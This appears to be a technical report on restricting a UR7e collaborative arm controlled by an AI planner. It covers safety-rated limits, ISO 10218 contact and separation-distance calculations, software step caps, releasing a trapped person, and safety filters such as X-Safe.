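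To avoid pinching, Universal Robots suggests clearing obstacles out of these regions, moving the robot, or using position limits to keep the arm out. Clearing obstacles doesn't reduce the arm's reach, but a trolley parked there later would bring the hazard back. Keeping the wrist within 750 mm reduces the floor area the arm can cover by 22%.

### What each safety function would do

The UR7e has 21 configurable safety functions. Some only exchange signals with other equipment. The table lists the ones that limit motion or force, with the accuracy Universal Robots states for each.

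| Safety function | Effect on an unintended full extension | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Joint position limit (5°) | Keeps the elbow from straightening | A bent arm that sweeps into someone |
| Safety planes (40 mm) | Keep the tool and elbow out of chosen areas | The rest of the arm, and any tool missing from the settings |
| Joint speed limit (1.15°/s) | Slows a sweep and the sudden joint movements near full extension | A slow outward push |
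| Tool and elbow speed limit (50 mm/s) | Slows a sweeping blow | A slow outward push |
| Force limit (25 N) | Restricts how hard a bent arm can press | High outward force from a nearly straight arm |
| Power limit (10 W) | Cuts torque when the joints turn fast | A slow push, which takes little power |
| Momentum limit (3 kg m/s) | Softens a blow | Pressure that builds up after contact |
| Stopping time and distance limits (50 ms, 40 mm) | Slow the arm so that it can stop within the set values | A person in the way, unless something else orders the stop |
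| Tool orientation limit (3°) | Keeps a blade pointing in a permitted direction | The extension itself |

Only the joint position limit and the safety planes can prevent the extension. The joint position limit does so more directly, by setting a single permitted range for each joint. A range that excludes a straight elbow must therefore lie entirely on one side of straight. For example, a range from 61 to 160 degrees of bend would keep a simplified UR7e out of the outer pinch region, with a 5-degree margin for the stated accuracy. It would also prevent the arm from switching between "elbow up" and "elbow down", the manoeuvre in DLR's jaw calculation.

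Safety planes are flat, so they fit the round boundary of an arm's reach poorly. If four vertical planes form a square around the base with its corners 750 mm away, the middle of each side is only 530 mm from the base. An octagon wastes less space but uses all eight planes the UR7e allows. Safety planes are better suited to fencing off a particular place, such as the edge of the bench where a colleague stands.

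The planes restrict only the elbow and the tool, and Universal Robots warns that other parts of the arm may cross them. The safety system represents the tool as one or two spheres, but until someone enters their position and size, it monitors only a single point at the tool flange. If the gripper picks up a knife that extends 20 cm beyond that point, the blade can stick out 20 cm past the plane. This is an easy mistake to make with an AI planner, which may pick up a different object for every request. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* also states that the safety system doesn't monitor how the end effector works, so it wouldn't stop a misdirected planner from dropping something heavy on a person's foot.

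Speed limits help most against a sideways sweep. Universal Robots considers the joint speed limit the function with the most influence on the energy transferred to a person on contact. As in DLR's clamping case, speed limits offer little protection from the slow outward push of a nearly straight arm.

The power limit has the same weakness. Power is force times speed, so if an arm limited to 80 W puts all of that power into an outward push, its hand can exert 80 N at 1 m/s but 1,600 N at 0.05 m/s.

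The stopping limits need a trigger, such as a floor scanner that detects a person. Universal Robots gives 300 ms as an example stopping time. An arm that brakes evenly from 2 m/s over that time travels 30 cm, which any safe-distance calculation has to include.

A second, stricter set of limits, which Universal Robots calls "reduced", applies when the tool crosses a chosen plane or an external device sends a signal. Under these limits, the example arm could still reach past 80 cm, but only slowly. The external signal can take up to 500 ms to take effect. An arm moving at 2 m/s covers a metre in that time, so a scanner has to detect people well before they come within reach.

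None of these functions can detect a misdirected plan. If the settings allow full reach at full speed, the arm can extend towards a person without exceeding any limit until it touches them.

### Who can change the settings

The integrator, the company or person who sets up the robot for a particular job, has to choose the limit values based on a risk assessment. Universal Robots supplies presets on a slider from most to least restricted, but describes them only as suggestions.

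Someone must enter the safety password to change a value. The arm powers off during the change and powers on again only after that person has applied the new settings and inspected them on the screen. The same screen shows a short code, the safety checksum, which changes with the settings. Universal Robots wants operators to check this code before they work near the robot.

A planner's movement commands can't raise these limits. If it commands 2 m/s and the limit is 0.25 m/s, the controller slows the arm or stops it. Universal Robots puts the probability of a dangerous failure at less than 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for each function, or less than about one failure per 5.6 million hours of operation. That figure covers faults in the safety system, but not limits that an integrator entered incorrectly or that someone with the password later loosened because the robot was too slow.

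The input that switches the arm between its normal and reduced limits is a safety input, and Universal Robots warns against connecting such inputs to ordinary control equipment. If an installer did so anyway, a planner that controlled that equipment could switch the arm back to its normal, looser limits while a person was still nearby.

### Limits in the planner's own software

Robot-learning software often applies its own limits to commands before they reach the robot's controller. LeRobot, an open-source library from the AI company Hugging Face, offers the two main types, which limit position and movement per command. In Hugging Face's *Processors for Robots and Teleoperators*, an example for steering a small arm with a phone restricts the hand's position to between −1 and +1 m on each axis and its movement to 20 cm per command.

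Neither limit would restrict a larger arm such as the UR7e very much. A box that extends 1 m from the base in every direction contains everywhere the UR7e can reach, so it would never prevent full extension. At 10 commands a second, steps of 20 cm would let the arm move at up to 2 m/s. However, Hugging Face advises users to start with tight bounds when they change the setup.

LeRobot can also cap how far a joint moves per command. An older LeRobot configuration file for Aloha, a research robot, sets this cap to 5 degrees by default "for safety purposes". In the current reference, Hugging Face's *Robots*, the cap is off by default on every arm that has the setting. UniROS's *Known limitations* warns that a robot learning on real hardware will make more or less random movements early on, and that the framework doesn't impose safety bounds on them, leaving those to the user.

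A UR7e project, *banana in pot hilserl*, uses a step size of 5 cm. Its position bounds are still placeholders, which the user has to tune on the real arm. Suppose the example arm has a 5 cm cap, no position limit, and a planner that issues 10 commands a second. The speed cannot average more than

$$0.05 \text{ m} \times 10 \text{ per second} = 0.5 \text{ m/s}$$

Now let a misdirected planner keep asking for points further out, starting with the hand 50 cm from the base. After $n$ commands the hand is at

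$$r = 0.50 + 0.05\,n \text{ metres}$$

Twelve commands, each within the step cap, move the hand 60 cm in 1.2 seconds, to the full 1.1 m. The cap slows full extension, but preventing it requires a position limit. With that limit set at 80 cm, the hand reaches the boundary at the sixth command and stops.

Slowing the arm to 0.5 m/s still helps, because a free blow at that speed has less than a quarter of the peak force of one at full speed, and the bystander has about a second to step back.

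But if a faster planner issues 50 commands a second, the same 5 cm cap allows 2.5 m/s, so developers should recalculate the cap whenever the command rate changes. A limit may also apply to each axis separately, so a combined movement can exceed it. One Hugging Face example for a simulated arm sets steps of 2.5 cm on each of three axes, which together make a diagonal step of 4.3 cm. At 10 commands a second, the 5-degree joint cap lets the example arm's base turn at 50 degrees a second, which moves a fully extended hand at nearly 1 m/s.

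A cap's effect also depends on whether it clips or rejects an excessive command. LeRobot's joint cap clips it, so the arm makes the largest permitted movement in the requested direction. The earlier unit error requests a point 40 m away, which a cap that clips would reduce to a harmless-looking 5 cm step. If the planner repeats the request, the arm is still fully extended after the same 1.2 seconds. When a cap rejects the command instead, the arm stays where it is, and the obvious error gives someone a reason to look for the cause.

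Limits in the planner's software are easier to adjust than safety-rated ones. A developer can set a circular boundary, or a different boundary for each task, without powering off the robot. They are also less dependable, because a bug or a careless edit can remove them without anyone entering a password. It makes sense to use both, with the planner's limit slightly inside the safety-rated one. The software then normally rejects a bad command, and the safety system acts only if the software limit fails.

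### What the limits cost

At 0.25 m/s, the hand takes 4 seconds to move 1 m. A limit on stopping time or stopping distance also slows the arm, by an amount that depends on its load and posture.

Limits can also cause nuisance stops, which interrupt work when nobody is in danger. The controller usually slows the arm before it reaches a position limit. If the arm still exceeds the limit, the safety system immediately cuts power to the motors, and someone has to restart the arm and may have to move it back within its limits. Universal Robots allows both the normal and the reduced limits within 20 mm of a plane that triggers the reduced settings, because an arm working exactly at the plane would otherwise keep stopping. A planner that repeatedly sends the arm to positions near a boundary would make nuisance stops more frequent, and a workshop that loses an hour a day to them has a strong incentive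 to loosen the limits.

Capping each command can make the arm's motion worse. Trossen Robotics' *Teleoperation* sets LeRobot's cap to 5 for a user's first session of remote control and warns that the motion may be less smooth. In the UR7e banana project, the developer can't reduce the 5 cm step without making the recorded demonstrations inconsistent with the robot's new movements, because the software divides each recorded movement by 0.05 to turn it into a training example.

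Keeping people away has the biggest drawback, because it removes the reason to buy a collaborative arm. Yet Universal Robots' tutorial for a first program tells users to keep their head and torso outside the robot's reach. That is sensible for a program that nobody has run before. But an AI planner may produce an untested movement for every request, so the precaution would apply whenever the planner is in use.

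### Releasing a trapped person

Stopping the UR7e can leave a person pinned against a wall, because none of the following stops moves the arm away. When the UR7e exceeds a safety limit, it loses motor power, and the joint brakes hold it where it is. The emergency stop button brings the arm to a standstill before cutting the power. When a scanner or similar device triggers a protective stop, the motors keep their power and the arm holds its position.

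If the force limit triggers a stop, the ordinary controller moves the arm back to where it was before it exceeded the limit. That could free a trapped person, but Universal Robots notes that this movement isn't part of the safety function. It shouldn't be relied on near full extension, where the force limit itself has an exception.

With the power off, rescuers have to force the joints to turn, which is possible because each brake contains a friction clutch that slips under a strong enough push or pull. Universal Robots says that freeing a clamped person this way takes two or more people. It also says that in some situations two or more people have to take the arm apart, but the warning directly below that statement forbids disassembly during an emergency. Rescuers should support the arm before they remove the power, because it could fall.

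A nearly straight arm is especially hard to push back towards its base. Suppose the elbow brake slips at 100 Nm, an invented figure. When the elbow of the simplified UR7e is bent 10 degrees, a push on the hand straight towards the base has a lever arm of less than 4 cm about the elbow, so it takes about 2,700 N to make the brake slip. If the base brake slips at the same torque, swinging the whole arm sideways takes only about 120 N at the hand, but this may drag the tool across the person.

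If the arm has power, a rescuer can use two gentler methods. In Backdrive mode, the rescuer holds down a button and pushes the joints by hand, and the robot releases only the brakes it needs to. In recovery mode, which starts after the arm has exceeded a limit, the rescuer can move the arm by hand or with arrows on the control screen. Robot programs can't run in this mode, and the arm is limited to 250 mm/s and 100 N, but the limits on joint position, tool position and tool orientation are off. A rescuer who presses the wrong arrow could therefore drive the robot's hand further into the person.

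Universal Robots requires the people who use its robots to be trained in emergency response. Training won't be enough for someone working alone beside the arm, because it takes at least two people to force the arm off someone.

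## ISO 10218 rules for contact force and for distance

People who set speed and force limits on an arm like the UR7e usually base them on ISO 10218, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 is for the robot's maker, and Part 2 is for the integrator and covers the whole installation, including the tool, the workpiece and the task program.

ISO 10218 offers two main ways to run an arm near people without a fence. Power and force limiting permits gentle contact, while speed and separation monitoring stops the arm before a person can reach it.

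### From three fixed numbers to limits for each body part

The 2006 edition of ISO 10218 required robots to meet one of three limits: a speed of 0.25 m/s, a power of 80 W, or a force of 150 N. Haddadin and colleagues objected that none of these limits had a biomechanical basis.

In 2016, ISO published separate contact limits for different parts of the body in the specification ISO/TS 15066. The revision of ISO 10218 that appeared in February 2025 took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 2 (ISO, 2025) now contains most of the specification. Zanella and colleagues report that the contact limits did not change. The EU listed both parts as harmonised standards under its Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

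The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot". An integrator can develop and validate only a collaborative application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece and task. A rounded, lightweight arm sold for work beside people therefore doesn't by itself make an installation compliant.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* also introduces two classes of robot. Class I covers robots too weak to pose a significant hazard and has lower requirements for the control system. An arm that can lift 14 kg is presumably in Class II, like nearly all other robots. The old speed limit remains only in a mandatory "reduced speed" function, which IBF Solutions lists with a ceiling of 0.25 m/s.

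In Part 2, the annex on separation distance is normative, which makes it part of the requirements. The annex with the contact limits is informative, or guidance, so an integrator could in principle justify other limits with good evidence.

### Where the contact limits come from

The limits are based mainly on a pain study at the University of Mainz. According to Zanella and colleagues, the researchers tested 100 healthy adults on 29 parts of the body and recorded the force and pressure at which slow, sustained contact began to hurt. Earlier recommendations from German accident insurers gave broader criteria for forces with a low risk of minor injury.

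A collision usually starts with a short impact, and people tolerate short loads better than long ones. ISO/TS 15066 therefore doubles the limits for contacts of less than half a second, except on the skull, forehead and face, where the limit is the same as for a slow push.

Pain normally begins before injury, so limits based on pain should be cautious. In the Fraunhofer bruising experiments, however, they weren't cautious enough for some places on the hand and arm. The doubling of the limits for brief contact has less support than the rest, because the Mainz researchers tested only slow contact and the factor of two comes from other work. ISO/TS 15066 acknowledges that its data are limited and may need revision.

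The arm has to stay within both a force limit and a pressure limit for each region of the body. According to IBF Solutions, the pressure limit usually matters for contact with edges on tools and workpieces, and the force limit for broad contact with the arm or a padded surface.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

An integrator can't set a robot to "280 N on the chest" and leave it at that, because in a quick blow the peak has passed before the arm can react. The limit has to become a speed that the arm keeps to before it touches anyone. ISO/TS 15066 uses the same spring model as DLR's peak-force calculation, solved for speed:

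$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}$$

$F$ is the force limit, $k$ the stiffness of the body part, $m_R$ the robot's effective mass and $m_H$ that of the body part. The combined mass μ is always smaller than either mass. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) notes that the specification derives the formula by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that the assumption is unnecessary, because any bounce comes after the force has peaked.

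The effective mass of a body part can differ a lot from its weight. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kg but has an effective mass of 2 kg, since part of the upper arm moves with it. A thigh weighs about 9.8 kg but has an effective mass of 75 kg, because someone standing on that leg can't pull it away.

For the robot, ISO/TS 15066 offers a shortcut: half the mass of the moving parts plus the load. The example arm weighs 14 kg, so with a 1 kg tool its effective mass is 8 kg. (The fixed base doesn't count as a moving part, so this is slightly too high.) The chest has an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a brief-contact limit of 280 N. Then

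$$\mu = \frac{8 \times 40}{8 + 40} = 6.7 \text{ kg}, \qquad v = \frac{280}{\sqrt{6.7 \times 25{,}000}} \approx 0.7 \text{ m/s}.$$

At full swing the hand moves at 2.3 m/s, more than three times as fast, and the formula predicts a force of about 940 N. To stay within the limit at full extension, the base joint can turn no faster than 36 degrees a second.

The result depends heavily on where the arm hits and whether that body part can move away. For clamped contact, Zanella and colleagues recommend using the slow-contact limit and treating the body part as infinitely heavy. The last column below follows this recommendation.

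| Body part | Stiffness | Effective mass | Slow-contact limit | Speed if free to move | Speed if clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 65 N | 0.14 m/s | 0.08 m/s |
| Chest | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 140 N | 0.69 m/s | 0.31 m/s |
| Back | 35 N/mm | 40 kg | 210 N | 0.87 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| Hand | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 140 N | 1.37 m/s | 0.18 m/s |

For the face and back, these inputs reproduce the speeds that Zanella and colleagues calculated for a Franka arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg. Their table implies higher speeds for the other two regions, 0.88 m/s instead of 0.80 for the chest and nearly 2 m/s instead of 1.4 for the hand. They seem to have used higher force limits there. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the back of the hand the same 140 N limit as this report's table, and 280 N for the first half second.

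If the control system can't tell which body part is in the way, the integrator has to assume the most sensitive one that the arm could hit, which at head height is the face. This limits the example arm to 0.14 m/s, or about 7 degrees a second at the base joint, so a sideways movement of 1 m takes 7 seconds. Zanella and colleagues estimate that a system able to recognise a person's unclamped arm or torso could let the robot move more than ten times as fast as one that always assumes a clamped face. But most industrial installations lack such a system, and a misdirected AI planner would be unreliable at identifying the nearest body part.

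These speeds are far below the 2.7 m/s at which DLR's volunteer was hit on the chest without injury. Part of the gap exists because the formula predicts the onset of pain, while DLR looked for injury. The mass shortcut explains another part. Using DLR's reflected mass of 4 kg instead of 8 kg raises the permitted speed for the chest from 0.69 to 0.93 m/s.

Even the shortcut needs information that manufacturers don't always publish. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, applied the specification to four commercial arms and found reliable manufacturer figures for joint masses for only one, the UR10e. For two others they used earlier researchers' estimates, and for the fourth they used the arm's total weight.

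### When a short squeeze counts as clamping

Suppose the arm pinches someone's hand against the bench, detects the contact and pulls back after a tenth of a second. The lower limit, for clamping, may apply because the hand couldn't move away, but the short contact suggests the higher limit.

Kirschner and colleagues trace this ambiguity to the definitions in ISO/TS 15066. The specification first distinguishes slow from brief contact by whether the body part can recoil. It later adds duration as a criterion, so a short squeeze fits neither definition. A guide from TÜV Austria, a testing company, counts contact of up to half a second as brief.

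For the example arm, the interpretation changes the permitted speed more than sevenfold:

- If the squeeze counts as brief and the hand as a free 0.6 kg mass, the arm may move at 1.37 m/s.
- If it counts as brief but the hand can't move, the limit is 0.36 m/s.
- If it counts as slow contact, the formula gives 0.18 m/s.

The first interpretation is hard to defend because it relies on the hand recoiling when the bench is in the way. Kirschner and colleagues consider it most realistic to treat the hand as immovable and the force as brief. On the same basis, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* gives 0.26 m/s for the UR10e, almost exactly the 2006 limit. An IBF Solutions article by a member of ISO's robotics committee explains the 2025 edition purely in terms of whether the person can get away, which would put the pinched hand under the lower limit.

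An integrator can avoid part of this argument by measuring the force with an instrument that imitates the stiffness of the body part. Each measurement covers only one movement at one place. A conventional program repeats the same few movements, so the integrator can test the worst of them. With an AI planner, the integrator would have to find the worst case that the safety-rated limits permit, even if the planner has never commanded it.

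### Why the contact limits don't cover a straight arm

ISO/TS 15066 covers only blunt contact with an arm that is not near a singularity. Kirschner and colleagues report that, according to the specification, sharp contact and contact near a singularity should be avoided in all cases. Full extension is a singularity, so the force method does not cover the most dangerous outward push. It also does not cover contact with a knife, because that contact is sharp.

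The mathematics supports this exclusion. The reflected mass in a direction $u$ is

$$m_u = \left(u^{T} J M^{-1} J^{T} u\right)^{-1}$$

where $M$ describes how the arm's mass resists the turning of its joints and $J$ is the Jacobian. At full extension no joint movement can push the hand further outward, so $J^{T}u$ is zero in that direction and the reflected mass becomes infinite. The shortcut still gives 8 kg. Zanella and colleagues warn that the shortcut permits too much speed wherever the true figure is higher, even though it is more often too cautious.

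Even with a better value for the mass, the formula can underestimate the contact force because it leaves out the force from the motor. When the elbow of the simplified arm with two 0.5 m links is bent 20 degrees from straight, the hand is 15 mm short of full extension. If the hand meets the chest of someone standing against a wall at this point, it is moving outward at no more than 0.18 m/s. The table permits 0.31 m/s, and with a mass of 8 kg the formula predicts a peak force of about 80 N, below the limit of 140 N. But the elbow motor can press with over 1,000 N in this posture. Straightening the arm would push the chest in by 15 mm, which takes 375 N at 25 N/mm. A real arm would flex and press less hard, as DLR's did against the dummy, but an integrator who checked only the speed would miss the problem.

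In practice, an integrator who uses power and force limiting also has to keep the arm away from full extension wherever someone could be trapped. Part 1 of the 2025 edition covers singularity in its requirements for the controls and for the instruction handbook.

### How far away a person has to be

Speed and separation monitoring doesn't depend on the body part, the sharpness of the tool or the arm's posture at contact, because it is meant to prevent contact with a moving arm. A sensor measures how far away the nearest person is, and the arm has to slow or stop if that distance falls below

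$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The table shows this calculation for a person walking towards the example arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm's hand swings towards them at full speed. The system takes 0.1 s to react, and the arm takes another 0.3 s to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
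| $S_r$ | How far the robot's hand moves before it starts to brake | 2.3 × 0.1 = 0.23 m |
| $S_s$ | How far the hand moves while braking | 2.3 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.35 m |
| $C$ | How far a body part can get past the sensor's boundary undetected | Depends on the sensor |
| $Z_d$ | Error in the measured position of the person | Depends on the sensor |
| $Z_r$ | Error in the position of the robot | Depends on the robot |

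The first three terms add up to about 1.2 m. The division by two assumes that the hand slows evenly.

A scanner near the floor detects a person's legs, but their outstretched hand may be most of an arm's length closer to the robot. An allowance of 0.85 m for this would raise the distance to about 2.1 m.

The usual figure for walking speed, 1.6 m/s, comes from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safety devices. A person running at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m in the same 0.4 s instead of 0.64 m, so the distance doesn't protect someone who rushes towards the arm or trips and falls into its path.

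More than half of the 1.2 m comes from the person's movement, so delays add a lot of distance. If the system took 0.5 s to react, as the UR7e can when an external signal switches it to reduced limits, the distance would grow from 1.2 to 2.8 m. Slowing the arm in advance shortens the distance. With the same braking strength, the arm needs 0.53 m at a hand speed of 1 m/s and 0.24 m at 0.25 m/s. A system that measures distance continuously can therefore let the arm work slowly while someone is fairly close and speed up after they leave.

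The distance rule works well against a misdirected plan. The arm must stop when the gap gets too small, whether a person walks towards the arm or the planner sends the arm towards someone standing still. But the sensor and the stop must work independently of the planner, because a planner that mistakes a person for an object would detect nobody nearby.

### Stopping an extended arm

An extended arm needs more distance from people because its hand moves faster and the arm takes longer to stop. For the same joint speed, stopping time is proportional to the arm's moment of inertia, which grows with the square of each bit of mass's distance from the axis. Part 1 includes a normative annex on measuring stopping time and distance, and an integrator should use the maker's measurements for the actual posture and load.

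A rough calculation of the trend treats the example arm as two uniform links, each 7 kg and 0.55 m long, with a 1 kg tool. The arm swings horizontally around the base at 120 degrees a second, and the base joint has just enough braking torque (about 48 Nm) to stop it in 0.3 s when it is straight.

| Hand's distance from base | Hand speed | Time to stop | Hand's stopping distance | Required separation | Person's distance from base |
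|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 1.3 m/s | 0.13 s | 8 cm | 0.58 m | 1.2 m |
| 80 cm | 1.7 m/s | 0.19 s | 16 cm | 0.79 m | 1.6 m |
| 110 cm | 2.3 m/s | 0.30 s | 35 cm | 1.22 m | 2.3 m |

The separation again leaves out the allowances. From the first row to the last, the reach less than doubles but the stopping distance quadruples. A heavier load also increases the stopping distance. If the gripper picks up an object that raises the total load from 1 to 5 kg, the straight arm takes half a second to stop and needs a separation of 1.8 m. An integrator who measured the stopping distance with an empty gripper would have set the boundary too close.

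Many installations use a fixed zone on the floor instead of tracking the arm. The zone has to be large enough for the worst posture, which for this arm requires a circle with a radius of 2.3 m, or about 17 square metres. Restricting the hand to 80 cm from the base removes less than a third of the reach but cuts the zone's area by more than half, to 8 square metres. The smaller zone is justified only if the limit is safety-rated, because the zone must still be large enough when the planner and its software are wrong.

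Even the smaller zone is too large for a colleague to work at the same bench. Someone 90 cm from the base would be inside it all day, so the arm would hardly move. An integrator can combine the two methods by running the arm at full speed while the zone is empty and at contact-limited speed while somebody is in it. The person at the bench then relies on the slower speeds in the body-part table, and on a limit that keeps the elbow bent, for protection.

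### Where people choose to stand

People also prefer to keep some distance from a robot, and how much depends partly on the robot's arms. In *CALM*, a study released in September 2026 for a 2027 conference, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027) had a humanoid robot walk towards 41 seated volunteers at 0.4 m/s. The robot, a Booster T1, was 1.18 m tall and weighed about 30 kg. It held its arms in one of four fixed postures, and each volunteer pressed a button to stop it at the nearest distance that still felt comfortable.

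| Arm posture | Forward reach of the hand | Average distance, smaller room | Average distance, larger room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical (arms down) | 0 cm | 62 cm | 66 cm |
| Flexed | 25 cm | 68 cm | 76 cm |
| Extended | 35 cm | 76 cm | 79 cm |
| Straight | 45 cm | 98 cm | 98 cm |

The volunteers stopped the robot 31 to 36 cm further away when its arms were straight, measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair. The straight arms reached 45 cm forward, so the added distance made up for only 70 to 80% of the extra reach. The robot's hands ended up 9 to 14 cm nearer to the volunteers than its body had been in the trials with the arms down.

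People can make a larger error when they choose their distance from a folded arm and the arm then extends. At the average distance of 62 cm, straightening the robot's arms would bring its hands to within 17 cm of the centre of the chair, roughly where the person's body is. This did not happen in the study because the robot held each posture for the whole approach. The bystander 90 cm from the example arm's base faces a similar risk. If the hand has stayed within 50 cm of the base all morning and then extends at full speed, it crosses the remaining 40 cm in 0.17 s, before most people could step back.

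The volunteers were mostly young people from a university, one small robot approached them slowly from the front, and they could stop it with a button. Standing workers who know a robot well might come closer, or might have learned to stay back. Preferences varied widely, and to suit 80% of the volunteers, the robot had to stop 88 cm away with its arms down and 147 cm away with its arms straight. Gao and colleagues want a robot to treat physical safety as a hard constraint, separate from these comfort distances.

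People's comfort near the arm is a poor substitute for the separation formula, because comfort depends on the posture they can see, while the formula has to allow for what the arm could do next. A circle marked on the floor at the arm's full reach plus the separation distance would show people how far away to stay, which is hard to judge when the arm is folded.

### Robots and places outside the standard

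ISO 10218 applies to industrial environments, where the public has no access and the people near the robot are working adults. The definition covers laboratories, pharmaceutical plants and warehouses as well as factories. Both parts exclude:

- consumer products for household use;
- service robots in places open to the public;
- medical and healthcare robots;
- robots that lift or carry people;
- military and police robots;
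- robots used underwater, in the air or in space.

The standard excludes many of the places where people imagine an AI-planned arm. It covers the example arm fetching a screwdriver in a workshop, but not fetching a bottle in somebody's kitchen or handing a patient a cup in a hospital. It also didn't cover the robot that hit a man in the nose while performing for a crowd.

ISO 10218 only partly covers robots that move around. Its definition of an industrial robot includes an arm on a mobile platform, so the standard can apply to the arms of a humanoid in a warehouse. It doesn't cover the hazards of the robot's mobility, such as the risk of the humanoid falling on someone. Part 1 also doesn't apply to robots built before its publication in February 2025, and arms can stay in service for many years.

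A company could follow the standard voluntarily in a home, and that would be better than having no limits. The separation formula would work fairly well there, except that a child may run at the arm faster than the walking speed used in the formula. The contact limits would work badly because they come from healthy adults, and a home may contain a toddler whose face is level with the table or an elderly person with fragile bones. A small kitchen also nearly always has a cupboard or wall that the arm could press someone against, so the speed limits for clamping would apply, including 0.08 m/s for the face.

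## Software that checks each action before the arm moves

A safety filter checks each action against the present scene, and changes or blocks any action that would break a safety condition. A fixed cap on commands, by contrast, permits the same 5 cm step in an empty room and next to someone's face. Some filters compute geometry and motion, such as the distance to a person and whether the arm can still stop. Others, often called guards or guardrails, use a language model to judge what an action means.

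### Slowing down before a boundary

A simple geometric filter ties the hand's speed to the distance left before a forbidden zone. If $h$ is that distance, the hand may approach at no more than

$$v \le \alpha h$$

where α is a constant that the engineer chooses. This is a control barrier condition. Suppose the zone begins 80 cm from the example arm's base and α is 2 per second. With the hand at 50 cm, 0.30 m is left and the hand may move outward at 0.6 m/s. At 75 cm, only 0.05 m is left and the limit is 0.1 m/s.

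Because the permitted speed shrinks with the distance to the zone, the hand never reaches the zone. In the fastest permitted approach, the distance left after $t$ seconds is $h_0 e^{-\alpha t}$, so an initial 30 cm shrinks to 4 cm after one second and about half a centimetre after two. Even if a misdirected planner kept requesting a point further out indefinitely, the hand would not enter the zone.

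Such a filter usually picks the permitted velocity closest to the one the planner commanded. If the hand is 5 cm from the zone and the planner commands 0.5 m/s outward and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the outward part to 0.1 m/s and leaves the sideways part unchanged. The arm can often continue its task, which it can't do after a stop.

The condition protects people only if the arm can brake hard enough to stay within the limit. Slowing as the limit falls requires a deceleration of $\alpha v$, which is 4.6 m/s² at the example arm's full speed of 2.3 m/s when α is 2. An arm that needs 0.3 s to stop from that speed can decelerate at about 7.7 m/s², so α must not exceed about 3.3. If α were 10, the arm could run at full speed until it was 23 cm from the zone, although it needs 35 cm to stop.

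People complicate this further because the zone around them moves. If someone walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, their speed uses up part of the allowance. With α at 2, the arm must have stopped by the time they are 0.8 m away, and it would have to retreat if they came closer.

### X-Safe and the operator who aimed for the obstacles

Many hand-designed barrier functions come without a proof that the arm will stay in the safe region, as Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, point out. Their filter, released in June 2026, doesn't need a hand-designed distance function. It treats each posture as a point in a space with one dimension per joint, and processes each action in three steps:

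1. It draws 1,024 random postures within one maximum step of the current one, adds some around the planned movement, and checks them all for collisions in a simulated copy of the scene.
2. Where it finds collisions, it cuts that side off the region with a flat boundary and samples again. It stops when a statistical test indicates that at most 2% of the remaining region is in collision, or after 12 rounds.
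3. It shortens the action to fit the region.

The third step, action masking, keeps the direction of the movement and scales its length. If the safe region covers 40% of the largest permitted step in that direction, every action in that direction shrinks to 40% of its length, even one that was already short enough to stay inside it. The arm therefore slows down as it nears an obstacle. If the statistical test still fails after 12 rounds, a fallback controller moves the arm towards the middle of the safe region.

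In the test closest to a misdirected planner, a human operator steered a real xArm7, a seven-jointed arm, and tried to drive it into obstacles. The filter stopped the arm or moved it away, but still let it grasp an object among three others. When an obstacle appeared partway through a run in another scene, the filter added it to the simulated copy, and the operator could no longer take the direct path. Beaudin and colleagues don't say how many runs there were, so the test shows that the filter can resist a hostile operator but not how often it would fail.

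They did count runs with learned planners. The simulated task, run for 200 episodes, was to move a can out of a crowded bin. The real arm ran 25 times per setting with an obstacle in the planner's usual path.

| Setting | Filter | Task success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm | None | 73% | 31% of time steps |
| Simulated arm | RAIL, an earlier filter | 53% | 0.8% of time steps |
| Simulated arm | X-Safe | 66% | 0.04% of time steps |
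| Real arm | None | 52% | Every run |
| Real arm | X-Safe | 44% | No runs |

The paper's text gives 0.02% for the simulated arm instead of 0.04%. Zero collisions in 25 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 11%. The filter also increased the time for a successful run on the real arm from 54 to 97 seconds. The remaining failures came from a deadlock near the obstacle, where the planner pushed the arm one way and the fallback controller pushed it back.

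At the settings used, the formal guarantee allows a 0.5% chance that more than 2% of a computed region is in collision. Converting this into a collision risk for one action assumes that actions fall evenly across the region, and a planner that keeps steering toward an obstacle breaks that assumption. The extra samples around the planned movement should help. But the guarantee also requires at least about 2,100 samples at these settings, if the formula uses the natural logarithm, and the experiments used 1,024.

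Beaudin and colleagues assume a scene that changes slowly and leave moving people to future work. Their filter also wouldn't prevent the arm from fully extending through empty air, because nothing collides. A developer could probably add this protection, since the filter needs only a yes or no for each posture and could count a nearly straight elbow as a "no".

### Shields for a learned arm near people

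To protect a moving person, a filter has to consider everywhere they could be by the time the arm has stopped. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes such a filter, called a shield, for an arm whose planner learned by trial and error. The planner chooses a new target every 200 milliseconds. Every 4 milliseconds, the shield plans a short movement towards the target, followed by a complete braking manoeuvre. It then compares the space the arm would sweep with the space a person moving at up to 2 m/s could reach in the same time. If the two don't overlap, the arm makes the planned movement. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

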